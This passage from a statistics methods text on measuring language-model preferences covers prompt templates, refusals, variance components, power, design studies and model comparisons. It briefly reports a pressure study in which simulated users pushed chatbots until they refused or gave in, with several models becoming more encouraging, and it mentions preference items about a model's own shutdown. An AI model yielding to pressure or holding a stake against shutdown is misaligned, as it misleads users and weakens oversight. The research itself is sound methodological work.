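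A separate model of refusal estimates how the chance of an answer depends on the language model, item and template. Here it would show that template B causes most of the refusals, which is worth reporting in itself. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of being given then restores the balance between templates and gives (0.80 + 0.52)/2 = 0.66. This estimate is correct only if, within each template, the language model would on average have made the same choices in the cases it refused as in those it answered. That assumption can't be tested from the answers alone, and REML relies on a similar one when some scores are missing.

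Bounds avoid the refusal model's assumption. The rate would be 0.49 if every refusal hid a preference for memory and 0.79 if every refusal hid a preference for free time. The distance between the bounds equals the share of refusals, so bounds go from informative to nearly useless as refusals become more common. Complete-case analysis is good enough when both bounds support its conclusion. Otherwise, the refusal model gives a more precise answer than the bounds, but only for readers who accept its assumption.

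All three approaches assume that a refusal hides a choice, but there may be no choice to recover. A model that declines to weigh its own shutdown against other outcomes may have no exchange rate between them. In that case, it is better to model refusal as a third answer, with its own probability for each item and template.

Singh and colleagues used a practical version of bounds for conversations that ended early. The LLM playing the user could stop once a chatbot had firmly refused or completely given in. Under pressure, 71 of 80 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in refusal, while 74 of 80 with Gemini 3 Flash ended because the chatbot had given in. The main analysis averaged only the turns that took place. The researchers then tried filling in the missing turns, first by repeating the last score, and then by assigning zeros if the chatbot had refused and the conversation's highest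 score if it had given in. Under all three methods, the same six models became significantly more encouraging under combined pressure. Filling in the missing turns raised the ratio between the highest and lowest model averages from 7.1 to more than 9, so the main analysis had probably understated the differences between models.

Malformed answers need the same treatment, and how they are handled sometimes changes the result. A scaffold called ReAct lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 percentage points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when those answers were dropped.

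The program that reads the answers may also be at fault. One of Gringras's scripts looked for a single capital letter and mistook the first word of "I can determine that" for an answer. Fixing this reduced the gap between two agent frameworks on a factual test from 48 percentage points to 15. Forced-choice studies are even more prone to this error, because "A" is both an option label and a common English word. Researchers should read a sample of raw replies from every combination of model and template before analyzing the choices.

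### What a share depends on

As with the deployment contexts, a few extreme items can make the template share look small by raising the total variance. Suppose ratings from 1 to 7 have a template variance of 0.10, a residual variance of 0.30 and an item variance of 0.60. Templates then account for 10% of the total. If the researcher adds several very bad and several very good items, the item variance might rise to 1.60, and the template share would fall to 5%. The template effect would still have a standard deviation of 0.32 rating points.

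Temperature has a similar effect. When Kunievsky and Evans lowered it, repeated answers varied less, especially in the smaller models. This raises every other component's share of the variance, even if the wording affects the answers as much as before.

Variance shares also depend on whether the unit is a single answer or an average. In Gringras's data, the scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variance, yet map-reduce lowered the safety score by 7.3 percentage points on average. The two figures are compatible because single answers are either safe or unsafe and so vary a lot. For such answers, 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about three percentage points between scaffolds. If each score were the average of 100 similar answers, the same effect would account for about 2.2% of the variance.

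Some published shares leave part of the variance out of the total. *CoMPASS* reports a 3.1% share for personas, but the total excludes variance explained by the fixed effects (the models and the kinds of pressure). The fixed effects explained 42.8% of all the variance, so personas accounted for about 1.8% of it. Ratios to sampling error are no easier to compare across studies. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* divides the standard deviation between settings by the typical standard error, and collecting four times as many answers would double that ratio without changing the settings' effect.

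Reporting standard deviations in the original units avoids most of these problems. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studied AI agents that shop for customers with different budgets. It varied the customer's description and the wording of the agent's instructions, and reported the effects in dollars. Changing the instructions produced a standard deviation of at most $5 for all budgets except $200, while changing the description produced one of $95 for customers willing to pay $300. A reader can judge whether $5 matters without knowing how varied the customers were. The figure still needs an interval because the study compared two versions of the instructions, and with only two, the true standard deviation could be many times larger.

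## How many templates, items and samples a study needs

Researchers do better to choose the number of templates before collecting data, because they can't later repair an estimate based on only two versions of a prompt. The standard method is a design study, which uses variance components from a small first study to project how precise a larger one would be with different numbers of templates and replicates.

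### From a pilot to a design

The pilot study should be crossed, with every model answering every item under every template and at least two replicates of each prompt. A mixed model fitted to the pilot data then estimates the variance components. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, divides each component by the number of levels of every facet in it. These numbers can come from any design the researcher is considering, not only the pilot.

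In Brennan's example, students write essays on several topics and several raters score each essay. The variance is 0.25 between students, 0.15 for the student-by-topic interaction, 0.04 for the student-by-rater interaction and 0.12 for the residual. Averaging over three topics and two raters reduces the three error terms to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, which gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Six topics and one rater would give 0.75 with the same number of scores, but students would have to write twice as many essays, so a fair comparison has to hold the total cost constant.

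This calculation for preference data uses the variance components from the worked example: 0.06 for model-by-item, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 0.30 for the residual. It assumes a budget of 60 calls for each model on each item.

| Templates | Replicates of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.88 |

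The sampling error is 0.30/60, or 0.005, in every row. Only the three-way term changes, from 0.20 with one template to 0.003 with 60. If the number of calls is the only constraint, the best design uses a new template for every call. Hung's projection of 38 formats comes from the same calculation, with formats in place of templates.

The numbers needed also depend on the claim. These coefficients apply to claims about how a model differs from other models. For claims about one model's own ranking of the items, three templates with five replicates each already give a coefficient of 0.82, using the earlier item and item-by-template components of 0.50 and 0.10.

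The accuracy of these projections depends on the pilot. If the pilot had 8 models, 15 items, 5 templates and 3 replicates, and the effects are normally distributed, its coefficient of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.64. The number of templates needed to reach 0.80, with three replicates each, could then be from about 11 to 41. With only three models and five items, the interval would start at zero and the pilot would be nearly useless for planning. The projections are more reliable for choosing what to increase than for setting the exact number. In simulations of LLM evaluations under standard settings, Messing found that the projections identified the most useful single change every time. A sensible compromise is to start with the projected number of templates, re-estimate the variance components halfway through, and adjust.

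Adding items makes the estimated variance components more precise, but it doesn't make the score for any one item, such as shutdown, more reliable. That is why the number of items doesn't appear in the coefficient. If a claim is about an average over items, such as how often a model accepts tasks in general, items are a source of error like templates, and their variance is divided by the number of items.

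### When a new template costs more than a new sample

Someone has to write each template, check it and perhaps translate it. Let $c_t$ be the cost of preparing one template and $c_s$ the cost of putting every item to every model once. A study then costs $n_t(c_t + n_r c_s)$, and the number of replicates that gives the smallest error for the money is

$$n_r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{MIT}}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_s}}$$

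With 8 models and 15 items, one round takes 120 calls and costs $1.20 at a cent per call. If a template costs $10 to prepare, the formula gives √(1.5 × 8.33), or about 3.5 replicates. Using anywhere from two to six replicates raises the error variance by at most 7% above its minimum. If an LLM writes the templates for a few cents each, the formula gives a number below one, so one replicate is best.

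In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula for coding tests, with problems in place of templates. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, and the curve was flat there too. If a problem costs ten times as much as the researcher assumed when choosing five runs, the interval is only 1.3% wider than it could have been. If it costs a tenth of the assumed amount, the interval is 9% wider.

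On that benchmark, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems had the same result on every run. The temperature was 0.3, so preference studies at temperature 1 may have more sampling noise to remove. In the worked example, unlimited replicates would narrow the interval by 37% compared with one replicate, with the number of templates fixed.

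The pilot needs at least two replicates, even if the main study will have only one. With one replicate, the three-way component and the residual merge into one figure, here 0.50. That figure is enough to project other designs with one replicate, but not to predict the effect of adding replicates. If the three-way component is 0.45 and the residual is 0.05, a design with one template and 60 replicates has a coefficient of 0.12. If the two values are swapped, the same design has a coefficient of 0.51. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark was to estimate this split, and that two or three runs were enough.

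A study should divide its forced-choice replicates between the two option orders, which requires no extra samples. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test by Wang and colleagues that used LLMs as judges and compared repeating one order with varying the order at the same cost. Varying the order raised GPT-4's agreement with human judges from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. Chance could explain part of these small gains. The better reason to vary the order is that repeating one order cannot remove a preference for the first option, however many replicates a study collects.

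Another way to use more templates is to stop crossing every template with every item after the pilot. *GYROval* also describes PromptEval, which tests each template on only some of the questions and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing scores. It recovered the spread of accuracy across 100 templates with the resources of two ordinary evaluations. In a rating study, however, if different items get different templates, a template that raises a model's ratings does so only for the items assigned to it, so the model-by-template effect becomes part of the error. Forced choices don't have this problem because such shifts cancel within each pair.

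### Power and its ceiling

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a model chooses free time over a harder task at an average rate of 0.60 across all templates, and a study tests whether the rate differs from 0.50. The rates under different templates have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a single answer has a sampling variance of about 0.24. With $n_t$ templates and $n_r$ samples of each, the power is approximately

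$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.60-0.50}{\sqrt{\left(0.10^2+0.24/n_r\right)/n_t}}-1.96\right)$$

With five templates, the power can't rise above 61%, however many samples the researcher draws. More samples can lower the standard error only to 0.10/√5, or 0.045, which makes a difference of 0.10 about 2.2 standard errors. Even 61% is an overestimate, because the normal approximation treats the spread between templates as known. A t-test on the five template averages, which estimates that spread from the data, has at most about 40% power.

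More templates remove the ceiling:

| Samples per template | Templates for 80% power | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 197 |
| 5 | 46 | 230 |
| 10 | 27 | 270 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 |
| Unlimited | 8 | Unlimited |

These figures also use the normal approximation. A t-test needs about two more templates in the third and last rows. Ten samples from each of 27 templates look like a good compromise here, since using five per template would save only 40 calls but require 19 more templates.

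The same ceiling on power applies to psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of pictures or words. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) considers experiments that compare two sets of pictures and have a medium-sized true effect, half a standard deviation. If there are eight pictures in all and differences between pictures make up 30% of the variance, the paper's formula gives a maximum power of about 20%, even with unlimited participants. If there are 32 pictures and those differences make up 10% of the variance, the maximum is about 99%. The paper cites a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants judging only 12 people or pictures. LLM studies tend to be even more lopsided, with thousands of samples and a handful of templates.

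Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging whichever sample has the larger variance component or, if the components are similar, whichever sample is smaller. They also advise using the same stimuli in both conditions where possible. Suppose a study tests whether a model accepts short tasks more often than long ones. Templates shift both acceptance rates together with a standard deviation of 0.10, and shift each rate separately with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring sampling noise, using ten templates for the short tasks and ten others for the long tasks gives the difference a standard error of 0.050. Using the same ten templates for both cancels the common shifts and reduces the standard error to 0.022, with half as many templates to write.

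### Simulating power

Formulas like these cover only simple designs. For anything more complicated, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend simulation in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*. Simulation also makes the assumptions easier to see. The researcher chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and takes the variances from the pilot. Each simulated study then draws new templates and answers from each template, and runs the planned analysis. The share of simulated studies with a significant result is the estimated power.

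For the example above, a few lines of R are enough:

```
power <- function(templates, samples, runs = 5000) {
  mean(replicate(runs, {
    p <- rnorm(templates, mean = 0.60, sd = 0.10)
    p <- pmin(pmax(p, 0), 1)
    rate <- rbinom(templates, samples, p) / samples
    t.test(rate, mu = 0.50)$p.value < 0.05
  }))
}
power(27, 10)
power(5, 1000)
```

The first call should give a power of just under 80% and the second about 40%. The line with `rnorm` matters most because it draws new template effects for each simulated study. If the program reused the pilot's templates every time, it would calculate the power for those templates only, and the ceiling would disappear.

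For a full mixed model, the R package simr does the same job. It repeatedly generates new data from a model fitted in lme4 and refits the model to them. Brysbaert and Stevens applied it to an experiment with 1,020 participants and 420 words that had found a 16-millisecond difference in reaction times. According to a formula, 40 participants would need 83 words for adequate power. When they drew smaller samples from the real data, they found that the formula had overestimated power, and that 40 participants with 40 words had a power of only 41%.

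"Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models: A Tutorial" recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time studies. That figure depends on how much reaction times vary, so it shouldn't be applied to LLMs. A study could also reach it by collecting 1,600 answers to one template, which wouldn't raise the limit that using a single template puts on statistical power.

The simulation is safer if it uses the smallest effect that would matter rather than the effect seen in the pilot. Pilots are noisy, and researchers are more likely to follow up those that happen to find a large effect. The simulation is also worth repeating with a larger template variance, since an estimate from five pilot templates could easily be half the true value.

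### Judges in one benchmark, items in another

The most detailed published design studies for LLMs are Messing's, and they concern evaluations rather than preferences. Messing's error formula covers an average score over N items, V templates, M models and R replicates. The models are either judges that score the answers or the language models being tested. In the notation used here, with J for the model and H for temperature, it is

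$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2_I+\sigma^2_{IH}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_{TH}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_J}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IT}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{IJ}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{TJ}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_c}{NVM}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{NVMR}$$

Here $\sigma^2_c$ covers interactions among three or more factors. Adding replicates usually helps least, because it reduces only the last term, which is already divided by every other sample size. Adding items reduces most of the terms, but not those for templates, judges and their interaction, so an evaluation with one template and one judge keeps the error from those terms however many items it has.

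The usual standard error reflects only the spread between items. In two applications, one on the safety of chatbot answers and one on political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the standard error from Messing's full formula. The full formula allows for new judges as well as new items and templates, so its standard error is too large for a claim that covers only the judges in the study.

In the safety application, three LLM judges rated 141 answers. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three templates instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many ratings. Keeping three judges but increasing to five templates and eight replicates would have required 120 times as many ratings as the one-judge, one-template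 design and cut the projected standard error by only another 5%.

MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is scored with an answer key instead of judges, and differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The design study therefore added questions first, and added templates only after it had used all 200 questions in the pool. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times with one template produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this design did.

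Neither application uses preference data. Safety judges rate other models' answers, and MMLU questions have correct answers, so these percentages don't measure how much a preference depends on its template. Forced choices with one-letter answers need no judge, but if a study uses an LLM to interpret free replies, its pilot should include at least two judges. Researchers studying preferences can use the same formula and should still run a pilot, but they can't assume that the best design for either benchmark will suit their data.

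### Near-duplicate templates

So far, each template has counted as an independent draw. Asking an LLM for 20 paraphrases of one question produces templates that resemble each other, and a quirk of the original question may survive in all of them. If the templates come in groups of m and their effects have a correlation of ρ within a group, the effective number of templates is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_t}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

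If a researcher writes four questions and turns each into five versions, and ρ is 0.6, the 20 templates provide as much information as 20/3.4, or about 5.9, independent ones. In the worked example, with three replicates each, the coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.61. When all the templates come from one question, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here, however many templates there are. The same kind of limit applies to the 50 templates in *Bouba Beats Kiki*, which share one seed question.

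The denominator is called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well it predicts real results, using math problems with many variants that differ in names and numbers. A score from 100 unrelated problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within a group was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 variants gave about as much information as 13 independent problems.

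Grouping matters much less when items in the same group are only weakly correlated. In a set of programming tasks that Qiu also analyzed, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation by 25%.

A study with only a few groups can't reliably measure this problem from its own data. Qiu resampled whole groups, a common way to get valid intervals. With two software projects, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating ρ in a separate pilot and widening the usual intervals accordingly raised coverage to about 95%. For templates, the pilot should therefore include several independently written questions, with at least two paraphrases of each.

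In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) find the groups automatically. Their method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters prompts with similar embeddings. It treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives more weight to numbers that fit the answers well. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, and the final score is the average over clusters, so ten near-copies count once. In four sets of prompts designed to make LLMs misbehave, the total number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent prompts. The correction also changed some average success rates, in one case from 0.31 to 0.26.

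Applying this method unchanged to templates would be risky. Good templates all ask the same thing, so an embedding might cluster them together even if models respond to them differently. Schwager and colleagues found that changing the option symbols from numbers to letters, which barely alters a prompt's meaning, often shifted answers more than a paraphrase did. For preference data, it makes more sense to judge templates' similarity by the answers they produce. Whatever their wording, two templates are near-duplicates if they shift preferences for the same items in the same directions.

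### Stopping early

A fixed design uses as many calls on easy items as on hard ones. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate every choice rate to within 0.05, with ten samples per template. An item with an average rate of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 between templates needs about 52 templates. An item with a rate of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.03 needs about nine. The researcher won't know these values in advance, but can check each item's confidence interval as the data come in and stop sampling that item once the interval is narrow enough.

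*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that recalculates a Bayesian credible interval after each batch of answers. It stops sampling when the interval's width falls below a chosen threshold or has nearly stopped shrinking. Pilditch tested it with a threshold of 0.05 on nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten answers each. The rule would have cut the number of calls by between 57% and 97%, and the scores at the stopping point differed from the scores from all the answers by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was largest when scores were close to the top or bottom of the scale.

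The saving depends on how oversized the original plan was, so a study that starts with two replicates has little to cut. A narrow interval can still be inaccurate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. The items need to come in random order, or the study might stop before it reaches the unusual ones.

A preference study with a stopping rule based on interval width must run its templates in random order, and the interval must account for the variance between templates. If the interval reflected only sampling error, the study would stop after a few hundred answers to the first template and report a precise rate for that template alone.

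*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes asking each item a few times, then dividing the remaining calls in proportion to the standard deviation of each item's answers. Two items with choice rates of 0.50 and 0.90 would receive the remaining calls in a ratio of five to three. If the first round is too small, it can miss the variation in an item's answers. With three calls, an item with a true rate of 0.80 gives identical answers 52% of the time, and the rule would then give it no further calls.

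In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a prior, so some uncertainty remains even after several identical answers. Before each call, their method picks the prompt whose next answer should reduce the uncertainty most. In one test, a judge compared replies from two OpenAI models to 80 prompts, to count the prompts on which one model won more often than a set threshold. The method needed less than half as many calls as dividing them evenly among the prompts. On a set of harmful requests, it saved almost no calls, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

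Preference researchers often want a similar count, the number of item pairs that a model decides clearly one way. However, the method by Kher and colleagues treats the prompts as fixed, so it reduces the number of replicates a study needs but can't reduce the number of templates.

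## Comparing the preferences of different models

Readers of preference studies often want to know whether one model differs from another, for example whether Claude minds being shut down more than GPT does. Two models may differ on one item, in their average over many items, or in how they order the items. If one model rates every item half a point higher than another, they differ on every item and on average but rank the items identically. Two models with the same average can also rank the items in opposite orders. Each kind of difference has its own standard error, so a study can measure one much more precisely than another.

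### The variance of a difference

Suppose models A and B answer the same templates. Subtracting B's average score on item i from A's removes everything the two scores share: the overall mean, the item effect, the template effects and the item-by-template effects. This leaves

$$\bar y_{Ai}-\bar y_{Bi} = (M_A-M_B)+(MI_{Ai}-MI_{Bi}) + \text{error}$$

The two brackets are the true difference. The error contains only the terms that differ between the models, and its variance is

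$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{MT}+\sigma^2_{MIT}}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_r}\right]$$

The factor of 2 appears because each model contributes its own error. A template distorts the comparison if it makes free time more attractive to A than to B, but not if it makes free time more attractive to every model by the same amount.

If each model gets its own set of $n_t$ templates, nothing about the templates cancels, and $\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_{IT}$ joins the numerator of the first fraction.

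For the average over $n_i$ items with shared templates, the error variance is

$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_{MIT}}{n_i n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_t n_r}\right]$$

More items reduce every term except the model-by-template term, which only more templates can reduce.

To compare how the models order two items, take the amount by which A prefers item i to item j and subtract the same quantity for B. Anything that raises all of one model's scores now cancels too, including the model-by-template effects. But the calculation uses four averages instead of two, so the error variance is

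$$4\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{MIT}}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_r}\right]$$

### Shared and separate templates in numbers

The worked example had variances of 0.06 for model-by-item, 0.10 for item-by-template, 0.20 for the three-way interaction and 0.30 for the residual. Add 0.15 for templates and 0.05 for model-by-template. With 15 items, five templates and three replicates, the standard errors in rating points are:

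| Difference between two models | Shared templates | Separate templates |
|---|---|---|
| On one item | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| On the average over the 15 items | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| In how much they prefer one item to another | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Sharing templates across models helps most with the average. A study with separate templates would need about 16 templates per model to match the precision of five shared templates.

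A difference on one item must exceed 1.96 × 0.37, or 0.73 points, to be significant. In this example, the model-by-item effects of two models typically differ by only about 0.35 points, so the study would miss most such differences. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 points would take about 22 templates.

The analysis also has to use the pairing. The common check of whether two models' confidence intervals overlap ignores it, because each interval includes the template effects that cancel in the difference. Here the separate intervals would overlap unless the models differed by 1.36 points, almost twice the correct threshold. The simplest correct method is to calculate one difference per template and analyze those differences. With five templates, a t-test on them uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which raises the threshold to 1.04. A mixed model fitted to all the language models in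 the study estimates the variance components from more data and can use a smaller multiplier, if the components are similar across language models.

For yes-or-no answers and forced choices, the shared effect cancels exactly only when models are compared on the log-odds scale, so a difference in raw choice rates still contains part of it.

Researchers usually compare whole rankings with a correlation, which measurement error lowers. In the example, two models' true profiles correlate at 0.50/0.56, or 0.89. If the models answered different templates, their measured profiles would correlate at 0.78. If they answered the same templates, the correlation would be 0.81, because the item-by-template effects would shift both profiles in the same direction. Researchers can correct for measurement error by also correlating each model's profile with its own profile under different templates, which gives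 0.88 here. Dividing the between-model correlation of 0.78 by this within-model correlation of 0.88 recovers the true correlation of 0.89. A study can estimate both correlations by splitting its templates into halves and correlating profiles only across the halves.

### How one template can reverse a comparison

Suppose A's true rating of an item is 0.35 points higher than B's. With one shared template and unlimited replicates, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25), or 0.71, so B's estimated rating would be higher 31% of the time. With five templates this would happen 13% of the time, and with 20 about 1%.

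The best data on how often this happens come from *BiAxisBias* (2026), which asked eight models about 200 statements that attribute traits to social groups. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across five equivalent questions. The models' ranking on four of the questions almost exactly matched their ranking in the pooled data, and on the fifth some models moved by up to two places. Shared template effects produce this pattern, but models with very different scores would keep their ranks even without them.

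Rankings were less stable when the prompts varied more widely, for example in the task or the role the model had to play. The researchers compared two ways to collect 200 answers per model, using the same prompts for all eight models. When all the answers came from one template, 20.6% of model pairs were in the opposite order from the full data, compared with 4.8% when the answers came from randomly chosen combinations of template and statement. Nine of the 28 pairs also changed order at least once across four task formats.

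Two models are most likely to switch ranks when their scores are similar. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Bangladesh, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models in Bangla under one wording and the most biased under another. But its score of 0.210 under the first wording was nearly tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.218, and most of Qwen3-8B's answers under the second wording came through different software. GPT-4.1-mini's score in Bangla fell from about 0.40 under the first wording to 0.14 under the second, which is harder to dismiss. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five paraphrases of an evaluation prompt. On a factual task, one model's rank ranged from first to last, but each ranking used only 100 samples, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

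### Common templates or the best one for each model

If every model gets the same templates, any template effects that the models share cancel out when they are compared, and the researcher has less room to influence the result. But a common template may suit one model's training better than another's, and the comparison then partly measures how well the template suits each model.

Benchmark researchers sometimes use the best prompt for each model. *State of What Art?* (2024) argues that the choice of score should depend on the purpose. A developer building an application around one fixed prompt cares about a model's best score, while the average over paraphrases measures how well the model performs across different wordings. These scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first at 0.74 when each model was scored on its best prompt, but they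 averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across paraphrases.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with five prompting methods and found that rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks when each model got its best method. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt but trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model had its best prompt. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the original lead may be due to chance. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If five equally good prompts had independent errors with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller because the prompts were tested on the same questions. *State of What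 Art?* advises developers to test the chosen prompt on new samples because of this inflation.

Preferences have no correct answers, so researchers can't choose a template by its accuracy. Choosing the template under which a model shows the strongest preference would bias the results toward strong preferences. Researchers can instead use criteria that don't depend on which item wins, such as few refusals, few unreadable answers and few choices that follow the option letter.

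Common templates are therefore the better default for preference studies. Native templates are most justified for technical details, such as the markers placed around each message in a model's training data, since the wrong markers can break a model's answers. If researchers suspect that wording also needs to suit the model, they can write a template for each model and give every template to every model. The model-by-template and three-way components will then measure how much the fit matters. If each model sees only its native template, no analysis can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

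### What pairing and averaging can gain

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing on tests with correct answers. Wang divides the noise in a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question. For two models that answer the same questions,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

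Models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. This makes the covariance positive and the difference less noisy.

Wang's main example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers per problem each lowers this to 8 points alone, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. The combination works better because pairing removes the shared difficulty of the problems, while averaging removes the random variation in single answers, which the models don't share.

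Pairing works equally well for preferences, where the consensus about items takes the place of the difficulty of problems. Averaging over replicates will usually help less, because it doesn't reduce the model-by-template and three-way terms. In the worked example, unlimited replicates would reduce the standard error for one item only from 0.37 to 0.32. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons, but all the data came from tests of correctness, so the same may not hold for preferences.

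Wang also warns that with enough averaging, even a true gap between 60% and 61% becomes statistically significant, so researchers need to decide separately how large a difference in preference would matter.

### Why more items may not help

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied generalizability theory to benchmarks on which an LLM judge scores other models' answers. Anand defines the minimum detectable difference as 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two models scored on the same questions by the same judges. With one judge, one run and a scale from 0 to 5, this minimum ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four question sets at their usual sizes. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was only 0.28 points.

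The term "minimum detectable difference" overstates what the test can detect, because a true difference of that size reaches significance only about half the time. A true difference would have to be 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. However, Anand's standard error allows for new judges and new questions, so the threshold is too strict for a paper that makes a claim only about its own judge. In addition, most of the 60 improvements came from benchmarks that Anand did not measure.

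The more important result for preference studies is a ceiling. The model-by-judge variance $\sigma^2_{MJ}$ is not divided by the number of questions, so with one judge the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_{MJ}}$$

On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six most recent ones. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which judges are considered acceptable.

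When a preference study averages over items, using a single template limits it in the same way as using a single judge. In the worked example, a study with one template can't detect an average difference below 0.62 points, however many items it includes. With five templates, the limit falls to 0.28 points.

Improving the question judges are asked can help more than adding data. When Anand replaced a generic scoring prompt with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.62 to 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.99 (interval 0.93 to 1.00), though that analysis included only 11 systems.

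This gives some support for using forced choices in preference research, but Anand's judges assessed quality, so the result doesn't show that forced choices give the same preferences under different templates. The pairwise format also added an order effect. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems. Because the effect varies this much, it doesn't cancel when researchers compare models, and the analysis needs a separate order term for each model.

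### What is missing without correct answers

None of these variance formulas requires a correct answer, so they apply unchanged to preferences. But a misread template is harder to detect in a preference study, because the result looks like a different set of preferences, whereas on a benchmark the model's accuracy would drop and researchers might notice.

A common measure of disagreement between two models is the average gap between their choice rates. Won and colleagues show that this can be misleading when one model chooses options by their letter and ignores the content, as DeepSeek did on all 18 of their dilemmas. Its choice rates stayed near 0.5, so it seemed to differ from every model with firm preferences, even though it never clearly took the opposite side. The researchers therefore separately counted the dilemmas on which two models favored opposite options, each by a margin of at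 least 0.1. These dilemmas accounted for 73% to 88% of the total gap between Grok-3 and five other models. The shares are imprecise because there were only 18 dilemmas, but they can't result from a model ignoring the content.

### These items or similar ones

A difference between models can hold for the items in a study without holding for other similar items. Keller and colleagues drew this distinction for accuracy in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report for the US standards agency NIST that tested 22 models. They point out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also have to allow for the choice of questions.

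For preferences, the earlier formula for an average covers only the items in the study. Generalizing to similar items adds $2\sigma^2_{MI}/n_i$ to the variance, because other items might have favored the other model. In the worked example, this raises the smallest significant difference from 0.33 to 0.37 points. A difference of 0.35 would therefore support the claim that A rates these 15 items higher than B does, but not the claim that A rates similar items higher.

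NIST notes that the usual standard error can also make intervals too wide when a claim concerns only the questions asked. This standard error is the standard deviation across items divided by the square root of the number of items, so it treats differences between items as error. A narrower interval that leaves out those differences is the right one for a study of those particular items.

### Other ways a comparison can be unfair

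Comparing average ratings can be especially misleading when models use the rating scale differently. Kriegmair and Wulff found that general response bias was especially large for ratings of how moral words are. Comparing how much each model prefers one item to another removes a constant shift in its ratings, but if some models use more of the scale than others, the analysis still needs separate thresholds for each model.

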